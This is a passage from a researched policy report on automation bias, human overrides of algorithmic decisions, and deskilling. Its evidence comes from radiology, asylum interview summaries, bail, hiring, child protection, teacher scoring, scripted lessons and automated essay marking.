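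In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 images with these false alarms as unremarkable when they worked without AI, but only 7 of 30 when they worked with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

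With 30 readings per group, the study is too small to show that experts are immune. Its results may also differ from those of the mammogram experiment because the kind of advice was different. A mark on a scan points the reader to a particular spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a suggested rating comes with nothing to inspect. A welfare program would be more like the mark if it identified the payslip behind a supposed overpayment, and more like the rating if it only announced a debt.

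Both studies support the claim that people with less expertise miss more machine errors. They do not test whether automation causes people to lose expertise, because the inexperienced doctors were mostly earlier in their careers and had not lost a skill to automation. Someone who practised for twenty years and then spent five years approving a machine's results might do better than a beginner, or might have picked up a habit of agreeing with the machine.

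Reviewers can also recognize the right answer and still act on the machine's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents, doctors training as specialists, classified breast images and recommended what to do next. They were given risk estimates from a language model that were sometimes wrong. When residents classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3 percent of evaluations.

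An assessor could record that a man cannot wash himself, then accept the machine's recommended hours of care even though they leave no time for washing. She may doubt her own conclusion, or expect more trouble for wrongly overriding the machine than for following it when it is wrong.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the fluent, assured text language models produce may convey more confidence than its content deserves, but found no study that directly tested whether this increases automation bias. Evidence on officials who review such text is also scarce. The fullest government evaluation comes from the United Kingdom, where the Home Office decides asylum claims.

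The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can be more than 50 pages long. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the tool. They reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. The quality of sampled decisions was similar in both groups, and no one interviewed for the evaluation felt that a summary had influenced a decision.

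The pilots could not show whether decision-makers notice faulty summaries, because technical specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Even after this check, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the information, though that was only about six of the 26 people who answered the survey. The interviews are also weak evidence, because people affected by automation bias would not normally be aware of it.

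The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a question in Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. If they do, they have what they need to catch a mistake. But the time saved in the pilots raises some doubt about how closely they read. The saving was 23 minutes, or 32 percent, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 minutes with it. Some users said the summary refreshed their memory of the case, which could have saved some time without making them less careful. Others may have skimmed the transcript because they thought they already knew what was in it.

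Skimming is particularly risky when a summary leaves something out. An experienced decision-maker may notice that a false statement looks odd, but can't tell from the summary that the applicant also described being arrested twice. That requires going back to the transcript, and the pilot version gave no references showing where each point came from. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, say government should use AI only if the people who work with it can verify that it is functioning correctly. Without references, this is slow, and a thorough check takes up much of the time the summary saved.

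After the launch, specialists no longer checked every summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in such samples was higher than in the pilots. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked failed, or 22 percent. The checkers may have used a stricter standard than in the pilots, or picked cases that looked doubtful, so the true rate could be lower.

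If the 22 percent error rate is roughly right, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries are faulty. Experts who check 0.3 percent see three of those 1,000 and will usually find one faulty summary or none, so decision-makers have to catch nearly all the others. Applicants cannot help because, according to Illingworth, they are not shown the summary, although they may correct the record of the interview.

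A faulty summary may not lead to a wrong decision, because the fault may be minor or the decision-maker may read the whole transcript and not rely on the summary. The Home Office could find out how many serious faults decision-makers miss by giving them some summaries with known faults, in cases where a second official uses the transcript to decide independently. The 9 percent of summaries that its specialists removed from the pilots would have been suitable for this test.

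## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Reviewers who notice most of a machine's errors can still make its decisions worse, because they also overturn some correct results. At the benefits agency in the earlier example, reviewers catch 240 of the 400 errors that the software makes in 10,000 claims. If they also override 3 percent of the 9,600 correct results, they create 288 new errors, which is more than the 240 they catch, and the agency would have been more accurate without the reviewers.

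The most serious objection to worrying about deskilling is that officials' judgment may be worse than the procedure that replaces it. If so, the public loses little when that judgment fades, and may even gain.

### When an override helps

If a decision has only two possible outcomes, then whenever an official and a machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, overriding raises accuracy only if the official is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides. For an official who overrides n results and is right in a share q of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

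n·q − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1),

which is positive only if q is above one half. The reviewers of the benefit claims made 528 overrides and were right in 240 of them, or 45 percent.

An official can meet this condition even if she is less accurate than the machine overall, as long as she doesn't override it every time she disagrees. Suppose software decides correctly whether 850 out of 1,000 applicants qualify for home help, and a caseworker deciding alone would get 800 right. They disagree about 250 applicants. The software is right about 150 of these and the caseworker about 100, so if she overrode it every time, the number of correct decisions would fall to 800. But in 60 of the 250 cases she has information the software lacks, such as that the daughter who did the cooking has moved out, and she is right in 45 of those. If she overrides only these 60 results, she corrects 45 errors and introduces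 15, and the total rises to 880. To do this, she has to recognise which of her disagreements deserve confidence, which is a different skill from deciding cases accurately.

The threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If failing to investigate a child in danger does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, a worker who overrides the software to start an investigation needs to be right more than 10% of the time, while a worker who overrides it to stop one needs to be right more than 90% of the time.

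### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since the 1950s. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians who weigh up a patient's data in their heads predict better than a statistical formula. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he reviewed the available studies and concluded that they strongly favoured the formula.

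Later reviews mostly support Meehl's conclusion. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and found that formulas almost always did as well as experts or better. Experts were more accurate in no more than 5 percent of these studies, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. But *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the formulas' average advantage was moderate, at about 10 percent, and that they did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which was limited to mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

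These reviews compare ways of combining information, which can include an interviewer's ratings. They therefore give reason to doubt that a caseworker should weigh Walter's unsteadiness against his forgetfulness in her head, but no reason to stop visiting him. Walter's council also can't assume that its score would do as well as the formulas in these studies, because it made up the weights and thresholds and never checked them against actual outcomes.

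The reviews compare experts with formulas, but an official who can override a formula sees its result first and then decides whether to depart from it. Economists have studied this situation in hiring and bail decisions.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire the person they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues mainly looked at how long new workers stayed, because turnover was costly and the median worker left after 99 days.

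Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer. But managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location.

Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds, and yellows who did so stayed roughly 12 percent longer. Greens who lost out to a yellow stayed only 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six firms with data on output, exceptions did not clearly raise output, so the managers do not seem to have been choosing people who left sooner but worked faster.

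The economists could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The results held when they considered only applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain the results. The economists also caution that a manager's own impressions may be worth more when the job is complex. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

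### Bail judges

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

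A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the records of judges who released almost everyone to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The economists then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that no judge would look bad merely for being lenient.

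They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These better judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After a case in which another defendant had committed a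 serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people. These contrasts are only suggestive, because the estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the "high-skill" group included every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent.

Years on the bench did not predict how well a judge did, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve experience for its own sake. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Perhaps the judges learned little from the job. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, the hearing generally took less than five minutes, and they could never find out whether someone they had detained would have behaved well.

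Judges also consider how a decision may affect them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, and suggests that it changed what judges risked by making them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in pretrial misconduct. Some overrides and some failures to override therefore reflect fear of blame rather than a different view of the defendant's risk.

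### Child protection workers

Overrides look better in child protection. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the call workers who use Allegheny's screening tool. According to Saxena and Guha's summary of the study, the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased, and the workers reduced this bias by overriding the tool.

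A smaller gap between Black and white families does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. If neighbours and schools have been quicker to report Black families, the county's records exaggerate the risk to their children, and overriding the score corrects for that. If the records are accurate, the same overrides could leave some children in danger. Finding out which is true requires information about the children from outside the child protection agency.

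In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records for this purpose in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The tool did not recommend a decision, and the workers did not have to use it.

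Children in families with a score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of this index fell by about 60 percent, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance. The trial had too few cases to show whether doctor-confirmed maltreatment also fell.

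The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They appear to have chosen better on grounds other than the score itself. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 percent when they didn't. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards when the teams had the score.

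Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to what the score omitted, most importantly the current allegation. Teams that had a score mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often in their notes, and nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. The workers may also have considered which children would benefit from a visit, which is more useful to know than which children were at risk, as the algorithm predicted. A child at high risk may gain little from another visit if an investigator has just been.

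This is good evidence that the score helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the score is weaker, because the law did not let the algorithm decide cases alone, so there was no algorithm-only group to compare them with. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

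The trial's closest test of overrides involved children who scored 20 but whom the teams chose not to investigate. These children later fared almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the harm index when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 worse when it had (p = 0.07). Teams that knew about the high score were apparently good at judging which of these children they could safely leave alone.

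In Colorado, the tool may have reduced racial bias in the workers' decisions, whereas in Allegheny it was the workers who corrected the tool's bias. Without the score, the Colorado teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

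The Colorado teams had an advantage over the bail judges because they heard the caller's account, which the algorithm lacked, and discussed it as a group. The judges worked alone from a report that contained everything the algorithm used and little else. The bail study also compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, whereas the Colorado trial compared people who had an algorithm with people who did not. So the bail judges might have done even worse without theirs.

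### What these studies cannot see

All these comparisons depend on recorded outcomes. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they had not used the random assignment of judges, they could only have put the share who did worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 percent. Welfare agencies might not assign cases at random, and in services such as home help they often have no recorded outcomes.

Averages over thousands of ordinary cases are also a poor guide to unusual ones. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has motor neurone disease, which the Australian aged care tool failed to flag as urgent. Getting every one of these cases right would raise assessors' overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which few studies could detect. The bail study ends in March 2020, when the city stopped using the algorithm because of the pandemic, so it cannot show whether judges or software would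 have handled a sudden change better.

Researchers may measure the wrong outcome. Colorado's algorithm predicted removal to foster care, which the child protection system itself decides. If the system has been too quick to remove children from poor families, an algorithm that repeats this pattern will look accurate, and a worker who resists it will look mistaken. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records. Arrests have a similar problem because they depend partly on where the police patrol, although Angelova and colleagues found much the same result when they counted only missed court dates. In Robodebt, the error was to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, so every false debt that Colleen Taylor objected to counted as correct by that standard.

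### Accuracy and system-wide faults

To make decisions more accurate, expertise is most worth preserving where officials learn something relevant that the procedure does not use, as caseworkers who visit people at home often do. Officials also need to find out later whether they were right, and few agencies arrange this. When an official and a formula use the same file to make a prediction, the evidence favours the formula, and an agency that lets its staff override it freely will probably make more mistakes. The agency could in principle let only officials with a good record override the formula. But the bail judges had heard about 600 cases each on average, and this was still too few to identify the good judges reliably.

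If officials have already lost skill when such a comparison is made, their overrides will look poor, and the agency will have a reason to stop allowing them. Officials would then lose one of their remaining reasons to practise making judgments.

Officials may also be worth keeping because they can recognise a fault that affects many cases, even if their individual overrides do some harm. Suppose overrides at an agency cause 100 more errors a year than they correct. Once in ten years, a faulty software update starts causing 2,000 errors a year. Experienced staff recognise the fault and get it fixed after six months, instead of the three years it would otherwise have taken. Over the decade, they prevent 5,000 errors and cause a net 1,000. The agency could avoid those 1,000 and still catch the fault early if staff recorded their disagreement without changing the result and somebody looked for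 patterns in the records.

Officials do not always respond to such a change. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers were only slightly more likely to override them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Anyone who had used the tool for a year could have seen that it no longer recommended release, so the officers probably had the skill to notice.

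## Scripted lessons, test metrics and automated marking in schools

Teachers see the same pupils on most weekdays of the school year, so they can often tell when a procedure gives the wrong result for one of them. Few benefits officials know their clients that well. There is also better evidence on codification itself in schools, because researchers have run randomised trials of giving teachers ready-made lessons.

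School authorities have codified most parts of teachers' work. Marking scales turn an opinion of a pupil's essay into points. The *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a guide from the state's education department, gives essays in grades 3 to 5 up to 4 points for developing ideas and up to 3 for standard English. Other systems score teachers or script what they say in class.

Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, scripts its staff's work in unusual detail. Teachers read each lesson from a tablet, including the words to say and when to wipe the blackboard, walk around the room or praise a pupil. School heads also have scripts, and check twice a day that each teacher is leading the class and is on the right lesson. But *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey by teachers' unions in which only 52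 percent of Bridge teachers said they always followed the guides, and a third said they followed them "from time to time".

### Houston's value-added scores

A value-added score is an estimate of how much a teacher has contributed to her pupils' test results. The Houston school district in Texas used such scores to appraise teachers from 2011 to 2015. A private company, SAS, calculated them with software called EVAAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains the basic idea, which amounts to

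index = (average growth of the teacher's pupils − average growth statewide) / standard error.

Growth here means the rise in test scores, and the standard error measures how uncertain the teacher's figure is. Teachers with an index of 2 or more received the rating "well above", and those with an index below −2 received "well below", with three ratings in between.

Suppose a teacher's pupils gain 17 points when the state average is 20. If the standard error is 2, her index is −1.5 and she is rated "below". A colleague with the same shortfall but a standard error of 1, perhaps because she taught more pupils, has an index of −3 and is rated "well below". The rating therefore depends on both the size of the shortfall and how certain it is. If the errors are normally distributed, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score below −2 by chance.

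Houston set a goal that at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective would leave, and judged school principals partly on whether the district met it. In practice, between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left each year.

Nobody in Houston could check the teachers' scores. SAS kept its formulas secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and neither could an expert witness with much more access to the code. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying SAS to rerun the whole district's analysis, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

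The principals' classroom observations could have been an independent check on the EVAAS scores. But the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors change their observation ratings to match the scores. The district denied this, and the judge found a genuine dispute about the facts. If the allegation was true, a principal who thought a low-scoring teacher was good had to give that teacher a low rating, and the district lost its best evidence of errors in the scores.

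In May 2017 the judge let the teachers go to trial on one claim, that they had no fair way to contest their scores, and rejected the others. The central issue was whether anyone could verify the scores. The judge did not find them worthless. One of the teachers' own experts had conceded good evidence of a link between the scores and teachers' effect on test results, and the judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

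The district had already dropped EVAAS in 2016. It settled in October 2017, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for dismissal, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, which was on the winning side, said the settlement ended the practice because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The dispute provides no evidence that Houston's principals had lost the ability to judge a lesson.

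### What ready-made lessons did for pupils

The best argument for scripting comes from Bridge. In 2016 a programme offered 10,000 scholarships to its schools by lottery, and more than 25,000 children applied. Gray-Lobe and colleagues compared winners with losers two years later. Among primary pupils who would probably otherwise have gone to a public school, winning raised the chance of attending Bridge by 35 percentage points and test scores by 0.29 standard deviations. Dividing 0.29 by 0.35 gives an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations for the children who attended because they won. These pupils learned in two years what others would have learned in nearly three.

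The gain went beyond memorized facts, and a test of creative thinking found no significant difference. But besides the script, Bridge had smaller primary classes than public schools (about 20 pupils, compared with 34), fewer teacher absences and a longer school day for younger pupils. The economists estimate that class size explains less than a fifth of the effect, but the trial cannot separate the effects of the script and the close monitoring that came with it. GI-ESCR's *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study on Bridge International Academies’* (2022) warns against using the results to justify for-profit schools and scripted teaching. Some of the study's funders had links to investors in Bridge, although none of the researchers took money from the company.

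*How to Build a Reader* (Andersen, Graffy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a lighter version in Ghana. The researchers randomly assigned 80 low-fee private schools either to carry on as usual or to use a reading programme for first-graders. Teachers in the programme received training, coaching and partly scripted lessons, and regularly assessed each child so that they could adapt their teaching. After nine months, their pupils were 0.50 standard deviations ahead of those in the other schools. The gains were largest in basic skills such as matching letters to sounds, and were not statistically significant for reading comprehension. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the programme, but outside contractors tested the children.

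Maths teachers in Virginia could choose whether to use the lessons tested in Jackson and Makarin's *Can Online Off-the-Shelf Lessons Improve Student Outcomes?* (2018). The experiment gave randomly chosen teachers free access to lessons built around real problems, such as how fast games consoles have improved. Some also received reminders and online support. The experiment covered 363 teachers and more than 27,000 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Providing High-Quality Online Lesson Plans to Improve Student Learning*. Teachers with support taught about two more of these lessons than the comparison group, enough to fill roughly seven days of the year.

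| Programme | Pupils | Gain in test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, Kenya | Primary | 0.81 |
| Bridge, Kenya | Pre-primary | 1.35 |
| Partly scripted reading lessons, Ghana | First grade | 0.50 |
| Optional maths lessons, Virginia | Grades 6 to 8 | 0.06 |
| Optional maths lessons with support, Virginia | Grades 6 to 8 | 0.09 |

The Virginia gains look small next to the others, but they came from a few days of teaching and cost very little. Jackson and Makarin compare the larger gain to replacing an average teacher with one better than 80 percent of colleagues. The trials also used different tests and started from very different schools, so the table can't be used to rank the programmes.

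### Weak and strong teachers

In Virginia, the pupils of the weakest teachers gained most. Bridge hired teachers with less education than those in public schools and paid them between a fifth and a third as much. Yet its effect was about the same for new and experienced teachers, and for teachers with high and low scores in their own school-leaving exams. Good lesson plans apparently make up for much of the skill a teacher lacks, as the AI assistant did for inexperienced customer-support agents.

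A compulsory script can raise the average quality of lessons while making the strongest teachers' lessons worse. Suppose five teachers would give lessons rated 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 on their own, and a scripted lesson is rated 6. Making the script compulsory raises the average from 5.6 to 6, but the pupils of the two best teachers get worse lessons. If teachers can choose whether to use the script, and choose well, the average rises to 6.8. Scripts are usually made compulsory because the weakest teachers may not choose well.

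Houston now decides school by school how much of this freedom to allow. The state took over the district in June 2023 and appointed a superintendent, Mike Miles, who introduced the New Education System model. *Houston ISD Takeover* (Templeton, Friedman and Heller, 2026) describes four levels of autonomy. Schools at the lowest level must follow the model closely and use scripted lesson plans, while a group of specialist schools at the top can choose their own curriculum. Even an excellent teacher at a low-rated school is therefore given a script. Miles said that all but five campuses would use district-developed lessons in 2025–26, according to Community Impact's *A tale of two districts* (2025).

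Government Technology's *Houston Schools to Expand 'Future 2' Model to More Campuses* reports that schools in the new system have improved faster than the district's other schools, but also receive more money per pupil. Schafler's *UH Report Finds Houston ISD Enrollment Decline Accelerated After State Takeover* reports that the number of first-year teachers has risen by 64.7 percent since the takeover. The share of teachers who were uncertified rose from 0.3 percent in 2016–17 to 19.8 percent in 2024–25. Only 58.6 percent of teachers stayed at their school from 2023–24 to 2024–25, compared with more than 70 percent before the takeover.

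This resembles the Dutch student grants department, which replaced its officials with form processors once the rules were detailed enough. But the figures do not show that scripts drove experienced teachers away, because the takeover also changed pay and supervision, and the share of certified teachers fell across Texas, from 92.5 to 85.2 percent. Whatever the cause, a district with many newcomers depends more on its scripts and would find it harder to give them up.

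### The essay that scored zero

Machines have replaced people more in marking than in teaching. They have scored multiple-choice answers in Massachusetts since the state's tests, known as MCAS, began. The state considered automated scoring for essays in the hope of reporting results faster, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). Gibson (2024) reports in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that New Hampshire had used computers to score most essays for at least five years when it temporarily returned to human markers. In New Jersey, machines alone recently scored about 90 percent of essays, according to a state spokesperson quoted by the newsletter ClassCloud.

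The Massachusetts software learns from essays that people have already scored, so it still depends on the marking scale and on experts who can apply it. People also score 10 percent of the essays a second time as a check.

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell thought that some pupils' scores in the preliminary MCAS results did not match their essays. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by a point or two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The district told the state, whose contractor found a technical fault and rescored the essays by early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong score, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state described this as one or two pupils in each of the 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays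 is an average of nearly ten per district.

The human check apparently did not expose the fault. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, about 140 would have been among the 75,000 essays that people rescored. But human markers often differ from a machine by a point, so 140 bad scores are easy to miss among thousands of ordinary disagreements. The teacher was looking at only a handful of essays and had read those children's writing all year, so a zero stood out.

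The teacher's discovery was useful because Massachusetts sends districts their preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, and because somebody had the power to order a rescore. Still, the published account mentions only one teacher, although schools in 145 districts had wrong scores. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10 percent of essays may not be enough.

Some marking errors are much harder to see from a classroom. The testing organisation ETS asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to score essays without showing it any marked examples. It rarely gave the top score, which may have disadvantaged Asian American pupils in particular, because human markers had given many of them full marks (FutureEd). A teacher with two such pupils would see two slightly low scores and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Someone would have to compare thousands of essays to find this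 kind of error.

### England's grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead gave each pupil an estimated grade in each subject and ranked the pupils within each grade. Exam boards then adjusted the grades with an algorithm, as Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020) describes. One of the algorithm's main aims was to prevent grade inflation by keeping the spread of grades similar to earlier years, according to the Economics Observatory.

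As a simplified example, suppose a school's past results suggest that two pupils in a class of 20 will get an A, but the teacher has given five As. The two pupils she ranked highest keep their As, and the other three drop to a B, however good their work was. The algorithm used the teacher's ranking of her pupils but largely replaced the grades she gave them.

The grading algorithm used in England in 2020 lowered around 40 percent of teachers' estimated grades at A-level, the exams that decide university places. After a public outcry, the government withdrew the calculated grades within days and gave pupils their teachers' estimates.

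Those estimates were generous, averaging about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, according to Tes' *GCSEs 2020* (2021). Grades come in whole steps, so removing half a grade on average means lowering roughly every second grade by one. Any correction of this size would therefore have lowered a share of grades close to 40 percent, so that figure alone is not evidence that the algorithm worked badly. The difficulty was choosing which pupils' grades to lower, because past results at a pupil's school are weak evidence about that pupil.

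Teachers were fairly even in their generosity across types of pupil and school. TeachingTimes' *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (2021) summarises research by the exams regulator, Ofqual, which found that most differences between these groups changed little. Because no one sat the exams, nobody can say whether the teachers' grades or the algorithm's were more accurate for individual pupils.

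Ofqual had tried to identify pupils for whom the model might be unreliable, and concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that appeals were essential. Its chair later said that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn similar models, and thought Ofqual's problem was more fundamental than the choice of algorithm. *How bad were Ofqual's grades* (Duong, 2020) adds that some teachers had knowingly or unknowingly fitted their estimates to their school's past results. Their pupils kept these estimated grades after the algorithm was withdrawn, and may have had no way to appeal.

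England's grading algorithm lasted only days, while Robodebt lasted more than four years. This was partly because many families received their results on the same morning, but also because schools had recorded a human judgment of every pupil before the algorithm ran. A pupil or teacher could therefore see exactly where the algorithm's result differed from the school's judgment.

### When AI plans and marks

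Much of the AI in these school systems is used by the people who write the lessons. The developers of Ghana's reading programme use it to draft lesson plans and adapt them for other countries. In a non-randomised pilot in Uganda, pupils taught with an adapted version scored about 0.51 standard deviations higher than pupils in similar schools nearby. Houston's school district works with an AI company that has produced thousands of reading passages, and uses ChatGPT to help teachers with special education paperwork. The district says AI will not replace teachers. Students there have complained that teachers must use AI-generated slides full of errors, according to Houston Press. If the students are right, teachers can presumably see the errors too but lack the authority to reject the slides.

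The trials of ready-made lessons measured what pupils learned, but did not test whether teachers could still plan a good lesson without the materials. In Ghana, observers rated the programme's teachers far higher than others, but those teachers were using the programme when they were observed. At Bridge, Gray-Lobe and colleagues found no clear difference in effectiveness between new and experienced teachers. New teachers are usually less effective, which suggests that teachers learn a lot in their first years. Bridge's script may bring newcomers up to standard at once, leave experienced teachers little room to improve, or both. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

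A teacher who asks AI for three ways to explain fractions and picks the best for her class is still practising judgment. A trainee who downloads a finished lesson every evening gets little practice in planning, but unlike a trainee caseworker, she sees the next morning whether her pupils understand the lesson. Bridge also tests its pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and uses the results to revise its scripts.

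Marking is different, because a teacher who hands it over loses information as well as practice. By reading thirty essays, she learns which pupils have stopped using paragraphs and which have suddenly improved. The teacher in Lowell could recognise a wrong score on a state test because months of ordinary schoolwork had shown what those pupils could do. If software had marked that work too, the zero might have looked like another low score. A school that wants its teachers to catch errors in official marking therefore has a reason to keep them reading some of their pupils' writing, even where software marks it just as accurately.

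## Ways to keep officials able to check AI

Governments often reassure people about an algorithm by promising that an official will check its results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and official documents that rely on such checks. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this checking.

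Green is pessimistic about the evidence, which shows that people both follow wrong advice and override right advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations are a popular remedy, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

A second objection is that the promise of a human check makes a bad system easier to adopt and leaves a junior official to take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because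 the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score is never allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it.

The studies of child protection show human reviewers doing better than this. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question. His pessimism applies best where the reviewer sees only the file the machine used.

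### Review before adoption

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision at all. The more a decision depends on individual judgment, and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the agency relies on people to check the results, it would also have to show that people can do so. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will do the job. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a procedure like this for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council has discussed their reports in public and voted.

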